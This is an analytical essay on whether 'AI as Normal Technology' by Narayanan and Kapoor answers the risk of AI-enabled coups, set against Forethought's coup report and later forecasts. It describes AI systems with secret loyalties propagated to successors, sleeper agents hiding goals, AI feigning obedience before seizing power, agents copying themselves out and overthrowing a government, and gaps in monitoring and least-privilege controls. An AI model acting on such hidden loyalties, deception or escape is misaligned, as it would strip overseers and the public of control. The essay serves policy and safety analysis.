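# Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" and the Risk of an AI-Driven Seizure of Power

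## What the essay claims, and what an AI-driven seizure of power would be

"AI as Normal Technology" is an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in mid-April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that artificial intelligence (AI) is the same kind of technology as electricity and the internet. In their view, it may transform society, but people and institutions can control it, and its effects will follow the patterns of earlier technologies. They argue against the view that AI will become a superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and begin to act as an agent in its own right. People who hold this view often fear that an AI, or a few people in command of one, could take control of a state or even the world.

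Ezra Klein called the essay "extremely influential" when introducing Narayanan, who now directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). The episode's title refers to a distinction important to Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that the thing to watch is power rather than intelligence. By power they mean the ability to modify one's environment, which is broader than political power, the control of people and institutions.

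### A description, a prediction and a prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor use the statement "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe current AI as a tool, not as anything like a humanlike mind, and predict that it will remain a tool for the foreseeable future. They also prescribe treating AI as something people "can and should remain in control of", and they think staying in control requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

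Narayanan and Kapoor present this as a worldview and do not try to answer every counterargument. They attach no probabilities to their forecast and offer it as the median outcome, the middle of the range they think likely. The forecast extends only to a world where AI is far more advanced than in 2025 but people and organisations are still in charge of it. They write "We do not know" about what comes afterwards. They suggest that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would look like, but would have wasted any effort trying to predict computers.

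The three claims bear differently on the risk of a seizure of power. If the prediction is right and organisations do keep AI under control, a seizure becomes less likely. The prescription offers weaker protection, because someone who wants to seize power is very unlikely to follow advice on restraint.

The word "normal" has misled many readers, and in September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, largely to clear this up. They explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Cars and social media affected society in ways nobody could have predicted from the technology alone, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. The spread of AI companions and the episodes the press calls "AI psychosis" have already surprised most observers, while the widely forecast manipulation of elections had not happened by the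 time they wrote. They concede that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been the title, but they kept "normal" to signal their opposition to the view that AI is an exception to everything learned from earlier technologies.

The guide also summarizes the thesis. A long chain of causes connects gains in AI capability to effects on society, and benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Individuals, firms and governments therefore get many chances to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor say this would hold even if AI came to improve its own design, because many of the limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems". The words "and should be" add a prescription to a prediction. The two authors acknowledge this elsewhere in the guide, where they stress that human and political choices could still bring about radically different futures,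 including the ones they think unlikely.

In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that does the research that produces better AI. The guide also points out that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. Believing that AI will change the economy slowly is therefore not a reason to think it safe in the hands of an ambitious general.

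The position has changed little since. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They again said that human and organisational change sets the pace of transformation. They called institutions an important source of stability in a turbulent period, but said they need serious reform.

### The argument that a coup may no longer need followers

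Within a day of the essay's publication on 15 April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published a Forethought report with very different implications, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Forethought is a research organisation that studies how societies might cope with the arrival of very advanced AI. An AI-enabled coup, as used here, is a seizure of state power by one person or a small group, made possible by control of such AI.

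The argument starts from the fact that nobody has ever seized or held a state alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders and a workforce to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely suffer even an attempt. Forethought's researchers attribute this to soldiers who stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same. The need for cooperation is therefore an informal safeguard, which would disappear if machines could do the work of soldiers and officials.

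The report concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for taking power, including weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and that can also control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. Forethought's researchers said that no such AI existed in April 2025, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years. They also estimated that if such a system needs no more computation than a human brain by 2030, an AI company could probably run millions or billions of copies around the clock.

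Given AI of that sort, they see three things that would raise the risk of a coup.

One is a workforce of AI systems openly loyal to a single leader. This could arise without a plot. In one of the report's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival power buys robots to replace its soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In some situations the robots will then carry out an illegal order that human troops might have refused. Governments could also end up with such a workforce by replacing officials with compliant software. Whether software could replace a civil service is disputed. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), deny that even human-level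 AI promises a truly "post-human bureaucracy".

An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the institution that bought it while working for someone else. Forethought's researchers think the likeliest culprit is an executive at a leading AI company who has already replaced most of the staff with obedient AI. That executive could order the systems to build the same secret loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on in turn until a descendant ended up inside military equipment. The evidence for this is limited. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, but Forethought's researchers considered these deceptions basic and easy to discover. They judged that in 2025 it would be very difficult to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent system without anyone noticing. They worry about a time when AI does the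 planning and few people are left at the company to notice.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Rising training costs leave fewer companies able to compete, and a government might merge those still competing into one national project. If AI research becomes largely automated, the leading project could pull far ahead of the rest. A chief executive or senior official in that project could demand unrestricted use of models that ordinary employees never see. That person would have better strategic advice, hacking tools and weapons designs than anyone who might want to stop them.

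These factors rest on different assumptions. Open and hidden loyalties become dangerous only once governments and armies have put AI into important roles. Exclusive access is dangerous even without that step, since on this account a company with fully automated factories could build a private force of drones before any army had bought one. The report's other military routes (a faulty chain of command, secret loyalties in military systems and hacking of those systems) all require the state to have deployed autonomous weapons first. The state would not need to have replaced its whole army for these routes to work, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the coup leaders could keep other units from intervening.

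A large historical record supports this argument's claim that coups have depended on cooperation. The claim about AI is a conditional forecast. The authors illustrate it with invented scenarios and give no numerical probability of a coup.

### People, machines and slow accumulation

"AI takeover" and "power grab" are loose phrases, and writers use them for at least three different events.

In an AI-enabled coup, people use AI to seize power. The AI may work exactly as they intend, so better alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as their developers or users intend) would not prevent such a coup and might make it easier to carry out.

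An AI could also seize power for itself, against the wishes of everyone including its makers, which would be a failure of alignment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), an earlier Forethought paper, lists AI takeover and "power-concentrating mechanisms" as separate challenges, but one could lead to the other. Forethought's researchers describe a plotter who relies on AI systems that only pretend to be obedient. The coup succeeds for a while, and then the systems take power from the plotter.

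Finally, power can become concentrated without a coup. A company can come to dominate a market, or a government can extend its surveillance a little each year, and every step may be legal. The line between this and a coup is also blurred. Political scientists call it backsliding when an elected leader removes checks and balances from within the system, and Forethought's report includes it because it can end with the leader dissolving the legislature. AI would help such a leader even without armed robots. Governments often hold legal powers that they lack the staff to use in full, and cheap AI labour would let them enforce the law selectively against opponents.

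### What Narayanan and Kapoor say about power

Narayanan and Kapoor never discuss coups, including the seizure of a state by people equipped with AI. They also exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves "classified capabilities and unique dynamics" and deserves a deeper treatment than they could give it. They repeat the exclusion when they later compare AI with nuclear power, though they agree that military AI is an area of concern. This is a reasonable limit for an essay about the civilian economy, but it leaves out the military, and most of the new routes to a coup that Forethought describes run through the military.

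The risks they discuss don't quite match a coup. An AI seizing power for itself falls under what they call catastrophic misalignment, which they consider by far the most speculative of these risks. Their examples of misuse are a phishing attack on a company's employee, cyberattacks and bioweapons. In each case an outsider attacks, and institutions defend themselves with measures such as email filters or checks on the purchase of dangerous materials. The likely leaders of an AI-enabled coup are heads of state, military officials and AI executives, who would not have to break through an institution's defences because they would be running it.

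Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly include gradual concentration of power among AI's systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that go beyond the effects of any particular AI system. They also list democratic backsliding, mass surveillance, the enabling of authoritarianism, job losses, inequality, entrenched discrimination and the decline of the free press. They argue that if AI is normal technology, these risks become "far more important than the catastrophic ...", because they come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests, with AI amplifying instabilities that society already has. They cite the Industrial Revolution, with its harsh working conditions and political upheaval, as a precedent.

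Narayanan and Kapoor raise concentration again when they discuss accidents. They accept that a company could grow so large that its carelessness would cause damage far beyond the company itself, for instance if one AI agent controlled almost every consumer device. They consider concentration on this scale a bigger problem than the accident, and give this as their reason for favouring decentralisation and resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, out of the same concern.

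Narayanan and Kapoor compare their worry to the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between "decisive" existential risk, an overt takeover by AI, and "accumulative" risk, in which lesser harms accumulate until society's structures collapse. Their emphasis is closer to the accumulative kind, but Kasirzadeh's account still relies largely on threat actors such as cyberattackers, "whereas our concern is simply about the current path of capitalism". They think such risks are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

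Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly worry in the essay about power concentrating gradually, but they only imply doubt about a sudden seizure. Readers have to infer that doubt from premises about other matters, which are that institutions adopt new technology slowly, that capability does not become power unless somebody grants it, and that people will keep supervising the AI they use. The inference may well be sound, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not draw it in the essay, and they could not have drawn all of it because they set military AI aside.

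Forethought's researchers do not seem to have pressed Narayanan and Kapoor on this point either, or to have published any direct answer to the essay. Forethought's report came out at almost the same time as the essay, so it can only be a rival argument, not a reply. The most direct reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*, a scenario of the rapid arrival of superintelligence, two weeks before the essay appeared. The reply disputes six theses, none of them about coups: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that control without alignment is enough, that policymakers may give "speculative" risks low priority, and that nobody should prepare for risks that are not yet close. Narayanan and Kapoor responded that the reply, written by Scott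 Alexander, mostly talks past them, because it treats recursive self-improvement as a crux of the disagreement and they do not.

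## Why the authors reject superintelligence, and whether capability brings power

In Part II of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they expect people to stay in charge of very advanced AI. They do not number their premises, but their argument is roughly as follows.

1. Intelligence is not a single measurable scale. Nobody has a good definition that works across species, so charts that place animals, people and future machines along one line mean little.
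2. What matters for AI's effects is power, the ability to modify one's environment.
3. People owe their power to knowledge and tools, not to biology. Modern humans differ little from their distant ancestors in body or brain, yet they can alter the planet's climate.
4. AI is another such tool. In most fields, AI acting alone will therefore not do much better than people working with AI.
5. People and organisations can therefore stop even very capable systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe.

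Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends mostly on the claim that AI alone will not outperform people who use AI. They accept exceptions such as chess, where fast calculation decides the game and a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think few real tasks resemble chess. Where speed matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part, and people stay in control of the whole system.

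The AI Futures Project answered the point about definitions with a joke from a half-serious 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues. By the same reasoning, no machine could be larger than a human, because size also has several dimensions and a long, thin snake is hard to rank against a person. Yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. This reply seems right, since the difficulty of ranking Mozart against Einstein is no reason to expect difficulty in ranking a far more capable machine against either. The comparison with size also applies to the argument about tools. A person standing on a train reaches higher than the train but contributes little of the height. Someone working with a sufficiently capable AI might contribute as little to the result, as already happens in chess.

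### Two places to break the chain

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the danger in two steps, in which growing capability gives AI systems more power and more power leads to people losing control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, so preventing that loss of control requires stopping one of the two steps.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about the first link, between capability and power. These people expect a capable enough system to acquire power whatever anyone does, so they work on alignment in the hope that the system will not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of relying on alignment and want to keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous power.

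Narayanan and Kapoor take their control methods mostly from ordinary engineering. Auditors can test a system before an organisation deploys it and at intervals afterwards, and circuit breakers can halt it when it crosses a safety threshold. Under the cybersecurity rule of "least privilege", each program or employee gets only the access the task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because they expect that either the person would approve actions without scrutiny or the system would lose out to a less safe competitor. They think the milder controls will spread mainly through market forces, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, but they also want regulation.

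The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, but doubts that they would hold against a much more capable adversary. It compares the problem to espionage, where an agency with excellent computer security may still have to worry about whether its own employees work for the other side.

Neither remedy is aimed at an AI-enabled coup, in which the plotters keep control of the AI they use. Least privilege, for instance, depends on whoever assigns the privileges, and a head of state who wants obedient machines in the army would deliberately give them access to weapons. Such controls could still stop a coup if several independent people had to approve the access, but the protection would then come from dividing authority among people.

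### Power over the environment and power over people

The essay's definition of power suits its main subject, humanity's relation to its tools. Technology has made humanity as a whole better able to modify its environment. This does not mean that any particular person has gained power over other people, because the others have the technology too. A modern government and the crowd protesting outside it would both look "superintelligent" to someone from the distant past, but knowing this does not help predict which of them will win.

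The premise about tools therefore covers a contest between people with AI and AI acting alone, but it doesn't settle one between two groups of people who both have AI. If the two groups' systems are about equally good, the defenders of a constitutional government have a fair chance, since they are likely to start with more people, more money and the law on their side. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism would then still apply. But if one group has far better AI than everyone else, Narayanan and Kapoor's premise implies that everyone else is at a serious disadvantage, as people whose power comes from tools are when they face people with much better tools. This is why Forethought's researchers count exclusive access to the strongest systems as a risk factor.

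Another gap remains even if no AI is superhuman. Coups have depended on the cooperation of soldiers and officials who could refuse. A leader could remove that dependence with AI that did their jobs adequately and never refused, even if it was no better than the best generals and civil servants. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that AI alone will never much surpass people working with AI, and a leader could still use it to replace the people whose refusal used to stop coups. Forethought's report does assume AI that is better than top experts, and some of its routes to seizing power, such as inventing new weapons, require it, but replacing reluctant subordinates does not.

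### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that many important tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that nobody can avoid because the events themselves are partly random, and that people already perform close to that limit. They predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. If AI did either, that would be evidence against their view of human limits.

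The AI Futures Project accepted that some forecasting error is unavoidable but saw no reason for the limit on accuracy to fall exactly at the human level. Someone in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters" who beat them, and the forecasting platform Metaculus then found better ways to combine many people's forecasts.

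The prediction is about teams in particular, so a fair test has to compare AI with a team of trained forecasters. If AI beat individual forecasters in a tournament, that would be much weaker evidence against the prediction than beating a good team. Only a clear and lasting lead over such a team would refute it. A tie would be hard to interpret, because both might have reached the limit of what anyone can foresee, or AI might be about to pass the human level.

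The prediction about persuasion is harder to test because it concerns getting people to act "against their own self-interest". Narayanan and Kapoor criticise the study *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* on this point. In some of its tests, people only reported whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. In others, they could give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without persuasion. Neither result shows much about whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous, and the researchers who ran the study acknowledged the problem. An experiment that measures changes in political opinion has the same weakness, however many people take part. Researchers could hardly run a decisive experiment, because they would have to persuade people to seriously harm themselves.

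This distinction matters for a seizure of power. An elected leader who dismantles checks and balances legally may need only a small shift in public opinion, which requires almost no sacrifice from each voter. A plotter who wants an army officer to disobey orders must persuade that officer to risk prison or death. If Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is true, it would offer some protection against the plotter but very little against the elected leader.

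### The objection from recursive self-improvement

The AI Futures Project calls recursive self-improvement its key point of disagreement with the essay. Its writers expected in 2025 that within two to ten years AI would begin improving itself, and would continue until it could do things that Narayanan and Kapoor consider out of reach. If so, the limits of today's AI are weak evidence about what later systems will be able to do.

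Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more research means faster progress, because AI researchers have historically crowded around popular ideas. They cite work by Johan Chu and James Evans showing that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more papers. They also expect the automation of research to increase gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement arrives. The AI Futures Project agrees that there is no single moment but isn't reassured, because continuous change can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

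Narayanan and Kapoor's more important answer is that the risks arise in deployment, however fast AI methods improve. This is less convincing for a seizure of power than for economic growth, because an AI company can use a new model internally on the day it finishes training it, without persuading any hospital, bank or ministry to adopt it.

The question of how close the loop is became much more urgent in November 2026. METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times being unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters took this to mean that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.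 They now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. As recently as February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

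A constant speed-up of 1.7 times would fit ten years of progress into about six, which would be remarkable but not an explosion. For an explosion, the speed-up has to keep growing, which requires each improvement in AI to speed up research more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. METR's estimate is evidence of a speed-up, but only indirect evidence of this kind of feedback.

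Another concern about the estimate is that Anthropic commissioned it and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors. Salvaggio pointed this out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), shortly before the company's stock market flotation. Anthropic's public position is more cautious than some of the forecasts built on it. The company's report *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but adds that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

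The amount of code per engineer has grown eightfold, but that almost certainly overstates the gain in progress. METR put the company's overall pace at only about double its historical rate.

### Christiano's estimate

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence existing within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, describes this as superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano separately estimated the risk that AI takes over within the year as closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers proceed at full speed and skip precautions that would slow them.

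His main short-term reason is the automation of AI research. In the longer extracts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that automation could rapidly increase the quantity and quality of the labour that goes into improving AI. He also thinks that companies would lose a lot by stopping halfway, that their security is too weak to keep others from stealing the systems or the methods behind them, and that their risk assessment may be too immature to notice when things start to go wrong. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises the scenario: a large group of AI agents inside a company gains effective control of it, copies itself elsewhere, takes over infrastructure connected to the internet and then overthrows the US government.

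This is one well-informed person's judgement, and Christiano stresses that the timing is very uncertain. It also concerns AI seizing power for itself. But a system able to overthrow a government would be just as dangerous if it stayed obedient, because whoever commanded it could use it to carry out a coup. If Christiano's doubts about control are right, the system is less likely to stay obedient, but the outcome is no better.

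### What AI agents can and cannot do in research

Kapoor and Narayanan have helped test the automation of research directly through CRUX, a project that gives AI agents long, realistic tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes the first test, in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention.

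The next test was much harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and further computing power for experiments. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not find the answers online. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

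They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and the repair of broken computing environments, but they lacked judgement. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. A repeat of one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures.

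Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Kapoor and Narayanan also have a public position that the result supports, although their co-authors include people from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. Kirgis and colleagues raise a larger uncertainty themselves. They do not know how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research, as opposed to steadily improving a measurable score. Agents are already good at improving such scores, so if that drives most of the progress, an agent with poor scientific taste could still speed it up a great deal.

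Narayanan does not rely heavily on the result. Commenting in September 2026 on a chart of automation at Anthropic, he wrote that these weaknesses might be overcome soon and set them aside. He relied instead on the difference between automating tasks and automating the whole research process. Software companies whose AI writes nearly all their code still need engineers, and he expects people to keep doing the parts of research that nobody can specify well enough to hand over to AI.

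### Self-improvement without superintelligence

Two months earlier, Narayanan (2026) had argued in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to an AI conference in Seoul, that even successful self-improvement need not lead to superintelligence. Companies could mean very different things by "self-improvement". At one extreme, a model proposes thousands of small changes to its own design and a program keeps those that work, which is not far from what automated tools have done for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the worldwide research community. Narayanan expects the near-term version to improve qualities that a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and to do much less for creativity, which nobody knows how to measure well.

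He also thinks the remaining obstacles lie outside the laboratory. However intelligent a system is, it cannot avoid the wait for a clinical trial that takes ten to fifteen years, and it cannot predict the exact weather a year ahead, because the atmosphere is chaotic.

These examples are convincing for medicine and weather but less reassuring about a seizure of power, which would not have to wait for clinical trials. Hacking, one of the abilities on Forethought's list, is close to an ideal checkable task, since an attacker either gets into the system or does not, and developers can practise on simulated networks. By Narayanan's own reasoning, self-improvement should help with hacking early. Building a robot army is different because it depends on factories and supply chains, which are the kind of outside obstacle he has in mind.

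Narayanan describes the future as a race between people using AI and AI acting alone, and says "I think we can ensure" that people win. This is more conditional than the essay's premise that AI alone will not be meaningfully more capable than people with AI. He now presents the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. In the lecture he said he was not losing much sleep over that prospect, but by September he was treating one form of it as a danger in its own right. He thinks "full" self-improvement, a closed loop with too few points for human oversight, could break the balance between human and machine control. He considers it a better target for regulation than computing power, and notes that OpenAI has also said it should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can do so safely.

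A rule against closed loops would also make a coup harder, because the people overseeing each stage of the research would have some chance of noticing a secret loyalty.

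## Whether slow adoption by institutions would stop a seizure of power

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because a new capability has little effect until people and organisations rearrange their work around it. In Part I of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they apply this idea to productivity and jobs. Slow adoption might also offer some protection against a coup, since armies and ministries would have to rearrange their work around AI too.

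### From invention to diffusion

"AI as Normal Technology" divides the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. For a disruptive technology, diffusion may require changes to organisational structures, social norms and laws.

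Narayanan and Kapoor see limits on the speed of invention, such as the cost of computing power, but their argument relies mainly on limits at later stages.

Innovation is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero could learn chess in only a few hours of playing against itself because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improve through a loop, in which better software allows more realistic driving, which produces better data. But that loop took more than two decades because developers could not put unsafe cars on the roads to learn. Tacit knowledge also slows innovation. Much of what people in an organisation know has never been written down, so developers may have to learn it afresh in each sector, or even in each firm.

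Adoption and diffusion are slowest where the stakes are high. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. One example of why caution makes sense is a tool from the health software company Epic, which seemed accurate at predicting sepsis in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing had partly relied on the doctor's own diagnosis. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration often enforce such caution.

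Even without safety concerns, organisations have to change before they benefit from a new technology. The essay's main historical example is electrification, as studied by Paul David. Its benefits didn't show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

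Narayanan and Kapoor cited an August 2024 survey which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. They argued that counting users exaggerates adoption because most people used generative AI infrequently.

### Adoption by late 2026

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* now uses data from the same survey series. In August 2026, 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, and 40.5% of workers used it for work. Using it took up 5.3% of work hours, more than the top of the 2024 range, and saved about 2.1% of work hours. Nordqvist (2026) reported higher figures for May in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, with 45.2% of workers using it for 6.3% of work hours. A fall of that size within three months may be survey noise.

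By the tracker's estimate, generative AI also reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. This is evidence against the essay's suggestion that AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC, although the comparison is still based on the number of users, not hours of use.

Use is also very uneven. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40% of occupations. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 adults and found that 55% of workers do not use AI regularly. The 9% who reported saving eight or more hours a week accounted for over half of the hours saved.

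Gains in national productivity are harder to find. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged that AI's effects on productivity were still small and that the recent pickup in growth probably had older causes. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Those figures measure spending on AI and the wealth it has created for shareholders. Furman called the signs that AI is making workers more productive "debatable and not large".

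Some economists are more optimistic. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the view that firms were entering a "harvest phase" after productivity growth doubled in 2025. This view relies on the "J-curve", in which productivity dips while firms learn to use a technology and then rises. Furman accepts a version of it. Feng (2026) reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* that Furman thinks perhaps 10% of firms have already found large gains and expects others to follow.

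The evidence so far fits Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast for the economy but cannot yet confirm it. We would see a slow start both in the early years of a forty-year diffusion and at the bottom of a J-curve that was about to turn sharply upwards.

### From slow adoption to a failed coup

Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply this argument to coups, but it suggests that a ruler who wanted to stop depending on soldiers and officials would need years to replace them with AI. The ruler would be using AI for some of the most consequential tasks a state performs, and somebody would have to buy the systems, test them, establish the legal authority to use them and rebuild units and offices around them. During those years, opponents could see what was happening and voters might remove the ruler. The work would also require the cooperation of many people, who could refuse just as soldiers can.

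The argument that slow adoption would stop a seizure of power relies on both delay and refusal, and refusal matters more. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread widely eventually. A state that automates its army over thirty years will end up as vulnerable as one that does so in three, unless someone uses the extra time to settle whom the machines obey.

Testing offers limited protection against a seizure of power. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an organisation will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less critical work. This is a good argument about an AI that misreads its instructions, which is the danger they have in mind. But a plotter would want a system that carries out every order exactly as its commander intends, and such a system would pass these tests easily. Testers would notice the danger only if they also checked how it responded to an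 illegal order.

### Counting the decisions

Whether slow adoption would stop a seizure of power depends greatly on who is attempting it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a head of government wants to automate the army, the national police and the domestic intelligence service. The legislature must approve the money. Then, for each force, a ministry must sign a contract, a supplier must agree to provide the system, an independent body must test it, lawyers must approve its use and commanders must put it into service. That makes 1 + (3 × 5) = 16 separate decisions.

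Suppose the chief executive of an AI company wants sole, unrestricted use of a model the company has not released. Two of the chief executive's own employees would have to agree, one to remove the restrictions and monitoring and the other to assign the computing power.

If *n* decisions each needed the agreement of a different person or body, and each had an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all would agree would be 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one refusal would be 1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>.

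| Illustrative case | Decisions | Chance of at least one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Head of government, three forces | 16 | 81% |
| Head of government, one force | 6 | 47% |
| Head of government, one force, using emergency powers to skip the budget vote, tests and legal review | 3 | 27% |
| Company chief, unreleased model | 2 | 19% |

The 10% is arbitrary, and the decisions would not really be independent. A ruler who appoints loyal ministers and commanders makes every refusal less likely, and can dismiss anyone who refuses and ask their successor. But one public refusal might encourage more. The example still shows that the protection shrinks quickly when a ruler needs only one force or can skip the normal procedure.

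After two decisions, however, the company chief has not seized a country and still needs armed force or the obedience of officials. The chief could turn the state's own automated weapons against it only if the state had already adopted some. If those weapons were secretly loyal to the chief, all sixteen decisions might be made as usual without protecting anyone, because the people making them would not know what they were approving.

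Slow adoption by institutions is a strong obstacle for a ruler who starts with a human army and has to follow normal procedure. It does little to stop the head of a company from acquiring a dangerous capability, though it may make it harder to use that capability to take control of a state.

### Attackers and leaders in a hurry

National averages of AI use are a poor guide to this risk because a plotter needs AI in only a few places. A coup could succeed in a country where AI was used in 5% of work hours if those hours included the work of the capital's garrison. Adoption can also rise quickly within one group. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, the share of US scientists' work hours involving generative AI rose from 3.9% to 10.1% in the year to mid-2026, though it had fallen from 12.7% in the first quarter.

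Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a scientist can simply start using a chatbot, whereas arming a machine is the sort of high-stakes decision they expect organisations to make slowly. That reply is reasonable for the police, but it is only a guess about armies because their essay leaves out military AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also limited the argument themselves. In May 2026 they wrote another Knight First Amendment Institute essay replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but not their view of safety. They explained that their forecast for jobs rests on slow diffusion, while the risk of misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders. An attacker, they wrote, "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

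Narayanan and Kapoor were discussing cyberattacks and biological weapons, but a plotter who hacks a military command system is an attacker in the same sense. After seizing a state, however, the plotter would need tax officials, police and judges to keep working, and replacing them with AI would take time. Slow adoption may therefore do more to make a coup hard to sustain than to prevent one.

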